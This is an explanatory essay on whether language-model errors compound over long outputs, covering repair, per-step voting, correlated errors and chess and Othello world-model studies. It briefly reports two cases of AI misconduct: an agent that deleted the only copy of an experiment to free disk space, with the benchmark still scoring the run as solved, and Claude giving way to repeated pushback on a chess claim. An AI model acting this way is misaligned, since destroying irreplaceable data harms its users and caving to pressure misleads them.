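τ is not always positive, although the comment argues that it must be because the model's text has higher entropy than human text. Suppose people choose between two words, picking the common one 90% of the time, and a model always picks the common one. Under the human distribution, the model's series of 100 such choices is more probable (one in 38,000) than a typical human series (about one in 10¹⁴). D, however, is positive whenever p and q differ, so in a long enough text the differences add up and can reveal that a model wrote it.

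Even where τ is positive, improbable text can still be correct. The post makes this objection, arguing that each step should be judged by whether it makes sense given the steps before it. A model that uses "however" slightly more often than people do will drift away from human text in this mathematical sense without getting anything wrong.

The commenter still reasonably worried that a model has few examples of what to do in contexts people rarely produce, so it has to generalise from more ordinary ones. How well it does so is an empirical question. By the end of the exchange, the commenter was "less and less convinced" that language models were doomed.

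### A proof with a minimum error rate

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a more general version of the exponential decay. An output of L tokens counts as acceptable if it is within a chosen distance of a reference answer. Suppose that at every step, as long as the output is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least e of exceeding that distance on its own. Then

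P(unacceptable output) ≥ 1 − γ × exp(−eL)

The factor γ is at most 1, and it falls as smaller deviations build up and use up part of the allowed distance. If γ is 1 and e is small, this limit is almost the same as the constant-error formula.

The result depends on a minimum error rate at every step, which Majumdar assumes and does not derive. That is also the disputed part of LeCun's argument, so the proof can't settle the dispute. Majumdar also assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference answer, so later tokens never undo an error. This is right for copying a text exactly, but it describes programming poorly, even though Majumdar suggests measuring distance for code by the number of failed tests. In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first, so a failing program can start passing tests when the model later writes a corrected definition.

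Majumdar also considers a perfect checker that inspects the output from time to time and corrects any deviation it finds. He proves that the checker can keep γ higher, which slows the decay, but the exp(−eL) factor remains.

### Tasks with many dependent operations

LeCun's slide cites as evidence *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study by Dziri, Lu and colleagues of the limits of language models on tasks that combine many operations. Miranda summarizes the result as a collapse in compositional depth, not in the raw number of tokens, as the problems get bigger. Depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A hundred separate sums take many tokens but have a depth of one, while a running total of a hundred numbers has a depth of about a hundred. On this account, the n in the formula should count the operations in the chain.

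Later models have managed much longer chains. In the test by Sinha and colleagues described above, GPT-5 usually got the right total for lists of more than 2,000 words. Miranda recalls that in 2022 a person had to watch almost every step a model took, but that by 2026 models routinely carried out tasks with many steps.

Miranda hypothesizes that AI companies reduced e with more and better data, more computing power and heavier training after the first stage, until models could stay correct for longer than most users needed. The basic design stayed the same. LeCun had acknowledged from the start that training could lower e, so this progress doesn't refute his formula, but it counts against his claim that these models needed a major redesign before they could produce long, correct outputs.

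## The view that errors are unequal and can be repaired

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied briefly to LeCun's argument that errors compound. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can get an intermediate result wrong, then notice the mistake and correct it. Suppose it writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then checks by adding 340 and 68 and gets 408. The chance of a wrong final answer rose when the model wrote 398 and fell after the check. Gwern argued that this chance could never fall if errors could only accumulate.

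The reply counters the claim that longer outputs must be less reliable. The probability that a text contains no errors can't rise as the text grows, since the 398 stays in the text even after it is corrected. But someone who asks a model to multiply usually wants the right final answer, and extra tokens can help the model reach it. The reply doesn't address the worry about drift into unfamiliar text, and Gwern's example shows only that models can repair their errors, not how often they do.

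### A few tokens that carry most of the risk

The constant-error formula treats every token as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into two groups instead. Key tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, like the name in a factual claim or a pronoun that refers to someone from three pages earlier. Grammar and the nearby words largely settle the rest, such as the "of" in "in front of". If m of the n tokens are key tokens, with error rate a, and the others have a much lower error rate b, then

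P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵐ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens. The figure comes from Fang and colleagues (2024), who measured how much better a model predicts each token with a long context than with a short one.

If key tokens were a fixed 9% of the text, their number would grow in proportion to its length, and the chance of success would still decay exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. The argument works only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that they do, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. They consider cases where the number of key tokens grows with the square root of n, grows with the logarithm of n, or stops growing at some maximum.

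The table compares these with proportional growth. It assumes 90 key tokens in the first 1,000, a 1% error rate on key tokens, and no errors on the others.

| How key tokens grow | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 40% | 0.01% | about 5 in 10⁴⁰ |
| With √n | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With log n | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all after 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

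If the number of key tokens grows logarithmically with the length of the text, making the text ten times longer multiplies the chance of success by 0.74, whatever the starting length. If it grows with the square root of the length, the chance still collapses, but the text must be 100 times longer to contain ten times as many key tokens.

The bottom row also depends on the ordinary tokens being almost perfect. If their error rate stayed at 0.001%, a text of 100,000 tokens would contain about one error from them, and the 40% would fall to 15%. Reliability levels off only if the error rates of ordinary tokens shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as in the earlier 1/k² example. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that these rates approach zero as context accumulates, which doesn't guarantee a finite sum.

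Their evidence is mostly indirect. For example, they cite a compression method that removed 99% of a model's context and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%, and they argue that this is possible only if the number of key tokens is effectively bounded. But that result shows how much of its input a model needs to read, not how many places in its output could go wrong. A minus sign in a line of algebra may depend only on the line above, so it wouldn't count as a key token in Fang's measurement, but getting it wrong can still ruin the answer.

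Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the number of key tokens and the two error rates are "not yet jointly measured on a single benchmark". The three growth patterns are therefore possibilities that nobody has fitted to data.

### Repair as a two-state chain

Miranda's two-state model of repair quantifies Gwern's point. With a slip rate e of 1% and a repair rate r of 20%, the earlier formula, r/(r + e), implies that a long output is on track about 95% of the time.

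How soon does it settle at that level? Write aₙ for the chance of being on track after n steps. An output is on track at the next step if it was on track and didn't slip, or was off track and recovered:

aₙ₊₁ = (1 − e) × aₙ + r × (1 − aₙ)

Starting on track, the solution is

aₙ = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With these rates, the chance of being on track after n steps is 0.952 + 0.048 × 0.79ⁿ. That is 99% after one step, 95.7% after ten and 95.2% after a thousand. Length makes almost no difference after about ten steps.

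Miranda expected this kind of curve from a model that works with a strict checker. The proof assistant Lean, for instance, accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof, so a model can try a different step after a rejection. Miranda proposed testing whether success rates at different lengths fit the two-state chain better than the constant-error formula, but reported no results.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. They had a label of correct or incorrect for every step of the software and terminal tasks. On software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

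If a correct step after a wrong one counts as a repair, the repair rate is 59.6% for software agents and 41.9% for terminal agents. The two-state chain then puts software agents on track 95% of the time and terminal agents 89% of the time. Yet only 30.5% of all runs with a mistake went on to solve the task. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. An agent that has misdiagnosed a bug can write correct code for the wrong fix. So the chain can predict success only if r is the chance of undoing the damage, which is harder to measure than whether the next step is correct.

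That chance depended heavily on feedback. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because their environment gave them less feedback to confirm a fix.

Some errors cannot be repaired. One of the agents ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. In chess, a model that plays an illegal move may take it back and play a legal one so that the game can go on, but its count of consecutive legal moves restarts from zero. At a 1% slip rate, the average perfect run is 99 legal moves long whether the repair rate is 20% or zero. Longer perfect runs require catching errors before a step becomes final.

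### Voting at each step

One way to repair errors is to ask the model for the same step several times and use the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In an earlier benchmark that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models wrote out the whole solution. The models did well up to five or six disks (31 and 63 moves), and then their success rate fell to zero.

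Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. Each call contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. Because no call included the earlier history, old mistakes and irrelevant text couldn't build up in the context. The system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. It discarded very long or badly formatted answers, since these were more often wrong.

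The prompt gave the model the full strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. The model didn't have to plan, so the experiment tested whether it could carry out simple instructions a million times. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, made every move correctly with k = 3.

A short calculation shows why so few votes were enough. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a given p, because the wrong votes would otherwise be split among several answers.

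1. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If the wrong answer has w votes, the right one has w + k, so the series has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ.
2. Swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer now wins, and this series has probability pʷ × (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ.
3. The original series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one.

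One answer is certain to get k ahead eventually, so the two chances add up to 1, which gives

P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

When p is 0.99, p/(1 − p) is 99. Each extra vote in the required lead then divides the error rate by about 99:

| Required lead (k) | Error rate per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 5 in 10⁴⁵ |
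| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes only slightly more than four answers per step on average, since nearly all the answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues could use a lead of three (k = 3) because GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was below 1%. They wanted a 95% chance of a perfect solution, which requires an error rate under about 0.36% when k = 3.

The constant-error formula still applies with voting, because each step can still fail and the steps' chances of success still multiply. But the error rate falls exponentially with k, so the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. LeCun had allowed that training could reduce e, and voting reduces it much further without training, provided that the model's errors differ from one sample to the next.

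### Why the errors have to differ

An average accuracy of 99% is not enough for voting to work. A model could be right every time on 99 steps out of 100 and give the same wrong answer every time on the remaining one. Every vote would then be unanimous, and voting would correct none of the errors. If the model is right 40% of the time on some step and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting lowers its accuracy on that step. With k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

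When the most common answer is chosen from several responses, wrong answers do much less harm if they differ from one another. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers correctly 30% of the time, gives no answer 10% of the time and is wrong the other 60%. The most common of 16 responses is correct 7.4% of the time if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if the 60% is split equally among 32 different wrong answers.

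Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors by giving GPT-4.1 mini the same 10,000 steps twice. No step went wrong both times. In the full run of a million steps, one step still needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, as the top disk. It moved disk 13 onto that peg, although disk 2 was on top. The wrong answers differed in how the new position was written, which split their votes, and the correct move eventually won.

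The method did worse on a puzzle with harder steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which equal numbers of red and blue pieces swap sides on a single row. It also supplied the strategy, asked for one step per call and took votes until one answer led by three. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour, which take 143 moves, but 16% of those with 12 of each, which take 168.

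Nearly all the steps had error rates close to zero, but on a few o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. It tended to leave out one piece when it copied a long block of the same colour. Taking more votes only produced the same mistake again. Unequal error rates help in the two-rate model, but here they make the method fail, because a perfect solution has to get every step right, including the one with the highest error rate.

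Pushkin and Abbé got past some of these steps by giving the model more context. When the votes on a step disagreed, they had the model predict eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before. They then counted what each prediction gave for the disputed step. At one hard step, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of the 12-piece puzzles and 76% of the 13-piece ones, using about four times as many tokens as plain voting.

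Voting also corrects errors only in the steps it covers. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a language model compute MD5, a standard code for checking files, through 196 dependent operations. One copy of the model kept track of the four numbers that pass from each operation to the next. Other copies did the arithmetic, and a majority vote among three samples decided each result. The vote removed most arithmetic slips, and nearly all the remaining failures came from the copy that kept track of the numbers. In seven long runs that copy skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47 of the 64, so a vote among several copies might well have repeated the skip.

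Evidence from votes on whole answers suggests that errors often repeat. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) looked at planning tasks on which the model Qwen3.5-9B had produced a correct plan but a wrong one had won the vote. In 24 of 25 cases, the same wrong plan won again in another run. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a model that reasons before answering makes fewer errors, but those errors more often give the same wrong answer.

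*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) puts a number on the loss. If the errors in N votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3.

Using several different models may help with this on some tasks but not others. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, which would make a mixed vote useful there. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that slips in reasoning vary between samples while gaps in knowledge don't, but they say they can't tell in advance which kind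 of error a task will produce.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying step probabilities also causes trouble outside language models. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes a common way to make almost anything look unlikely, which is to list the stages it has to go through, give each a probability and multiply. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

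Yudkowsky blames three errors, and each has a counterpart in the argument about long outputs. The most important is multiplying the overall probability of each stage instead of its probability given success so far. Someone who had watched Trump win four stages should have raised their estimate of his chances in the fifth. Likewise, in the earlier example of chess games from common and strange openings, a model that has got through 30 moves is probably in one of the easy games, so its chance of getting the next move right is higher than its average accuracy.

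People also overlook other possible routes to the outcome, such as when a model can repair an error or finish a sentence in several acceptable ways. And they prefer moderate-sounding probabilities for each stage, which let them make the product as low as they like by adding stages. A modest-sounding error rate of 1% per token amounts to an average of ten errors in every 1,000 tokens, so anyone who picks that figure for illustration has already assumed that long outputs will fail.

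The main objection is that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is a good method. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that every probability in the estimate was conditional on the earlier stages going well. Kaufman added that businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it does much better than guessing the total directly. A commenter on a Facebook post by Kaufman recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and then adjust the next probability far enough.

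Kaufman is right about the method, since the chain rule makes the product exact when each factor is conditional on everything before it. Yudkowsky's warning applies when people have to imagine the factors, as they do for a single election. With a language model, people can measure the factors by running the model many times and counting how often step 41 is correct among the runs whose first 40 steps were all correct.

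## Two readings of a long run of legal chess moves

In 2023 people shared many games in which ChatGPT played one illegal move after another, and they usually concluded that it didn't know how to play chess. It did much better when each message contained the full record of the game so far, presumably because that looked more like the game records in its training data. In one such game, the human opponent chose a deliberately bizarre opening, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, played only legal moves and gave checkmate on move 19. With this kind of prompt, it could usually play for 20 to 30 moves before trying an illegal one.

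### The case that the model learned the rules

The argument from a long legal run to knowledge of the rules has three steps:

1. The position is new. Chess games diverge quickly, so after a strange opening the model can't be copying its moves from a game in its training data.
2. Guessing would soon fail. There are 4,032 ways to name a starting square and a different finishing square, and only about 30 of them are legal moves in a typical position. Even a guesser that was right 70% of the time would get through 30 moves only once in about 44,000 games.
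3. Whether a move is legal depends on where the pieces stand and how they move. A model that is neither copying nor guessing must be using both kinds of information.

There is good evidence for the first step. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models from scratch on 16 million games people played online. The models read the games one character at a time and had no other information about chess. Of the larger model's moves, 99.8% were legal. Karvonen compared 100 of its games with the training data, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a training game.

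Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested for copying more directly, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, recorded only as lists of squares. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

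The second step rules out crude guessing, but not habits that usually produce legal moves. A habit that works 99% of the time would produce 30 legal moves in a row in 74% of games. The third step is also weaker than it looks, because a model could use information about the pieces through one general rule or through thousands of partial ones.

### A board inside the network

A model that has learned to follow the game should have some internal record of where the pieces are. To test for this, Toshniwal and colleagues wrote the type of piece before the move in some training games, such as "N" for a knight. After training, they could give the model a list of moves followed by "N", and its next token would be the square where it placed a knight. They counted an answer as correct if a piece of that type stood on the square and could legally move. With 15,000 training games, the model was correct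 91.3% of the time when given the type of piece that moved next in the real game. With 200,000 games, it was correct every time for that type and 99.6% of the time for other types.

Li and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state of each square from the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong for the network trained on random games and about 26% wrong for an untrained network. The untrained network is the right comparison because even random calculations preserve some information about the moves.

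A probe may find information that the network never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour switched, then checked whether the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions did respond to such edits, which is evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

The probe was another possible weakness. Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear one, and a powerful enough probe might compute the board from information about the moves rather than read it from the model. Karvonen recounts that Nanda and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. With those labels, a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, could also read the board.

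Karvonen's best linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in the larger chess model, compared with 74.7% in an untrained one. Karvonen then found a piece the model was about to move and deleted it from the model's internal board, leaving the game record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were typically attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also made nearby pawns less distinct in the internal board, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

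These results don't depend on one type of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways.

### The case that the model learned many habits

An accurate internal board doesn't show how the network computed it. In standard chess notation, you can usually locate a knight from the latest "Nf3" in the record, because the knight stays on f3 until it moves again or the opponent captures it. A model could place most pieces this way without following the game from the start. It could also learn that a player can usually recapture on the square where the opponent has just captured something. These rules of thumb have exceptions. For example, the knight on f3 can't move if that would expose its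 own king. But other rules of thumb can cover many of the exceptions, and a model with enough such rules might play for a long time without an illegal move.

In 2024 researchers found something like this in an Othello network, which seemed to work out the board from many small rules, each about a few squares. Some of these rules were wrong part of the time. One applied when a player put a disc on A4 and there were already discs on B4 and C4. It marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, even when B4 or C4 wasn't. Other rules usually corrected the mistake in later layers. Some units responded mainly to the move number, which is a useful clue because corners and edges are rarely playable early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it had a compact general method as well.

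This counts less against the view that the network learned the rules than it first appears to. After working out the board, the network has to decide which moves are legal. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move on some square legal, and three of the network's eight layers contained units that recognised about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. A complete list of the patterns would be Othello's rule for legal moves written out case by case, and applying it to a correct board would identify the legal moves in every position. The network's errors would have to come from patterns missing from the list, or from the rough methods it uses to work out the board.

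The architecture may also keep a network of this kind from using a neater method. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. The Othello network can't do this, because it finishes working out each board in its later layers, and the early layers that process the next move can't access that result. It has to work out the whole position afresh from the list of moves in only eight layers, so many local rules applied in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

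The timing of errors in a game doesn't settle the matter either. The Spectator reported on a tournament between language models in August 2025, where the openings often made sense but serious errors appeared later. The article took this as a sign that the models were repeating openings from their training data and had a deficient "mental model" of the game. That may be right, but tracking the board gets harder as the list of moves grows, so a model that does track it could also make more errors later. Karvonen's small models are a better test, because they kept making legal moves in games that weren't in their training data.

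### As much of the board as prediction requires

An intermediate view is that a model learns the board only as far as this helps it predict the next move. Training rewards only good predictions, so if a fact about the position rarely affects what people play, a model can get it wrong and still predict almost as well.

Toshniwal and colleagues' results fit this well, because their model did worse on moves that people were less likely to make. In the test described earlier, 97.7% of its answers were legal when it had to move the same piece as in the real game, and 91.9% were legal when it had to move a different piece that could also have moved. The same rules apply in both cases, so a program that applied them to a correct board would score 100% on both tests.

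The model also did not fully separate the legal moves from the illegal ones. For each piece, the researchers looked at as many of the model's most probable answers as the piece had legal squares to go to, so five answers for a piece with five legal squares. On average, 85.6% of these answers were legal. The researchers had expected a result like this because the training games contained sensible moves, not every move the rules allow.

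The internal boards in Karvonen's models also had errors. For the smaller model, the best probe classified 99.1% of squares correctly, an average of about 0.6 wrong squares per 64-square board. Yet 99.6% of the model's moves were legal. Some of the mistakes may have been the probe's, but a model can also be wrong about a rook in a far corner and still find a legal pawn move.

Karvonen found that the models had also learned about players' strength. A probe could tell from the larger model's activations whether a player's Elo strength rating was below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained model. A player's strength doesn't affect which moves are legal, but it helps predict which one comes next.

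This view might also explain a result in Othello. Li and colleagues' network made illegal moves 0.01% of the time when trained on random games, but 5.17% of the time when trained on championship games. In a random game every legal move is equally likely, so the network has to learn all of them to predict well, whereas experts never play most of the bad ones. But the random collection was also about 180 times larger. Karvonen suspected that the smaller dataset caused the errors, and the chess model's 99.8% legal-move rate after training on 16 million human games supports that explanation.

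If the intermediate view is right, a long run of legal moves in ordinary games is good evidence that the model can follow ordinary games. It is much weaker evidence about how the model handles positions that people hardly ever reach. Assessing that would require tests designed to look for failures in those positions.

### What an illegal move can show

Suppose a model moves its king, brings it back to its starting square, and later tries to castle. This is illegal because a king that has moved can't castle. The model may never have learned this rule, or it may have learned it but lost track of the king's earlier moves. The legal-move rate counts both errors the same way.

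An illegal move sometimes suggests why the model made it. In an example from Toshniwal and colleagues, White has a bishop on f1 and a pawn on g2, and g1 is empty. If the model tries to move the bishop sideways to g1, it may not have recognised that the piece is a bishop. If it tries g2, it has moved diagonally, as a bishop should, but seems to have missed the pawn. In one of the 2023 games, ChatGPT had reached move 33 with two extra queens when it tried to capture one of its own queens, and asking again didn't help. It had played dozens of moves without capturing its own pieces, so it had more likely lost track of a queen than failed to learn the rule.

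Ignorance of a rule can also cause a model to lose track of the board. In *en passant*, a pawn captures another pawn without landing on its square. A model that didn't know this rule could leave the captured pawn on its internal board and try to move it several turns later. Other gaps in a model's knowledge of the rules may never lead to an illegal move. When a pawn reaches the far side of the board, the player exchanges it for a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and nearly everyone takes a queen. A model that had learned only the queen option could choose it every time and never break a rule. Even a perfect legal-move rate therefore can't show that a model knows everything the rules permit.

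A model that is given the current position doesn't have to work it out from the list of moves. If it still plays illegal moves, it has either misread the position or misapplied a rule. Giving it a list of legal moves should remove these causes too, but some models given such a list still can't finish a game.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, had more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it made three invalid attempts in a row at one of these actions or went ten exchanges without moving. Models without special training in reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games in this way, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, had no such losses and won all 30 games. Many of the other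 models failed to follow a simple procedure, which is a problem regardless of their chess ability.

This matters for the claim that leading models have no adequate internal board, which comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a note on a York University website. The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the note using data from a benchmark of the same name. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), jonathan, who posted the note, explains that Claude at first disputed that language models fall short of a competent human at chess, then agreed after repeated pushback. Claude's agreement is therefore little reason to believe the claim, and the argument has to rest on the data.

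In the note's main experiment, an unspecified version of Claude Opus went from 8% legal moves to 73% when it was given a list of the legal moves. The note presents this as confirmation that the model couldn't keep track of the board. But a player with that list doesn't need to know the position or the rules, so the improvement can't show which of them the model lacked. The note partly acknowledges this. Strangely, 27% of the moves were still illegal, even though the model only had to copy one from the list. These errors resemble the instruction-following failures that Kolasani and colleagues found, and the same problem may explain some of the errors made without the list.

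### How often current models play illegal moves

The note's other evidence is a score called coherence, which multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915. Neither share can be more than 1, so at least 91.5% of its games had no illegal moves.

To turn this into a rate per move, assume that the model makes 40 moves in each game. The constant-error formula then gives p⁴⁰ = 0.915, so p is 99.8%. The same calculation for the five models with the highest scores gives:

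| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | Legal moves, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% | 99.3% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | 99.2% |

GPT-5.4 made one illegal move in 450 and lost one game in 12 to an illegal move. The same result sounds like a serious failure to understand chess when counted by game, but like an occasional slip when counted by move. The note adds that people who know the rules virtually never make such moves, which is a fair point about reliability, though it gives no data for people. Still, a model that had no idea where the pieces were could hardly play 449 legal moves out of 450.

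Newer models have similar rates. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a public leaderboard, unconnected with the note, with models released as late as November 2026. Each model receives the current position as well as the list of moves, and the leaderboard gives the share of its moves that were legal at the first attempt. The last column below applies the constant-error formula to these rates. The words in brackets show how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

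| Model | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt | 40-move games with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 99.6% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (no thinking) | April 2026 | 20 | 93.1% | 6% |
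| GPT-3.5-turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8% | less than one in a trillion |

Several of these rates come from very few games. If Gemini 4 Carbon's 13 games averaged 40 moves, its 99.8% would mean a single illegal move. Still, legality doesn't simply improve with each generation of models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the 2023 model that Carlini used, does about as well as the best models of late 2026, and so does Karvonen's model, which is much smaller and is never given the position. The 8% in the York note also looks odd next to the leaderboard, where every version of Claude Opus, back to the one from March 2024, played legal moves at least 85% of the time without a list to choose from.

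Forfeit rates depend heavily on whether a model can try again. On this leaderboard, a model that plays an illegal move gets one more attempt, and it forfeits the game only if that move is illegal too. GPT-6 Astra's error rate is 0.5%. If its second attempts were as accurate as its first attempts and independent of them, it would forfeit about one in 1,000 40-move games. If it always repeated its mistake, it would forfeit 18% of such games. Anyone comparing forfeit rates from two benchmarks therefore needs to know the retry rules of both.

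The York note also attributes weak play to losing track of the board. The leaderboard gives little support for this. GPT-5, at its medium setting, made no illegal moves in 22 games but is rated only 1085, while Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867 with a legal-move rate of 98.2%. A program that picks randomly among legal moves is rated 400.

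## Whether the error rate stays constant as a task goes on

One way to test whether a model gets worse as a task goes on is to have it repeat one easy step many times. If the error rate rises, the length of the task is the likely cause. This is harder to test with chess games, because a late position differs from an early one in many ways besides the number of moves before it.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

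Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If the first two words are worth 88 and −31, the correct replies are 88 and 57. The prompt contained the whole dictionary and the words arrived in order, so the model needed no outside knowledge or plan, and any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

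The models had to reply with only the total, without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% at turn 15.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An error carried forward in the total therefore counts only once, so the errors on later turns were new. A minority of the errors were failures to follow the required format. Qwen3-8B, for example, often wrote out the whole sum when it should have given only the total.

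When the researchers asked for only one part of the step, either looking up numbers or adding two given numbers, the models stayed nearly perfect over many turns. When they supplied each number and asked for a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell fastest when the models had to both look up the numbers and keep the total.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones. They chose what share of these replies were wrong and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

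When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in the history, the lower the accuracy at the same turn. Since the history was equally long, the planted errors must have caused the extra decline, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from next-token training, which teaches a model to continue a text as it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong totals will probably contain more of them.

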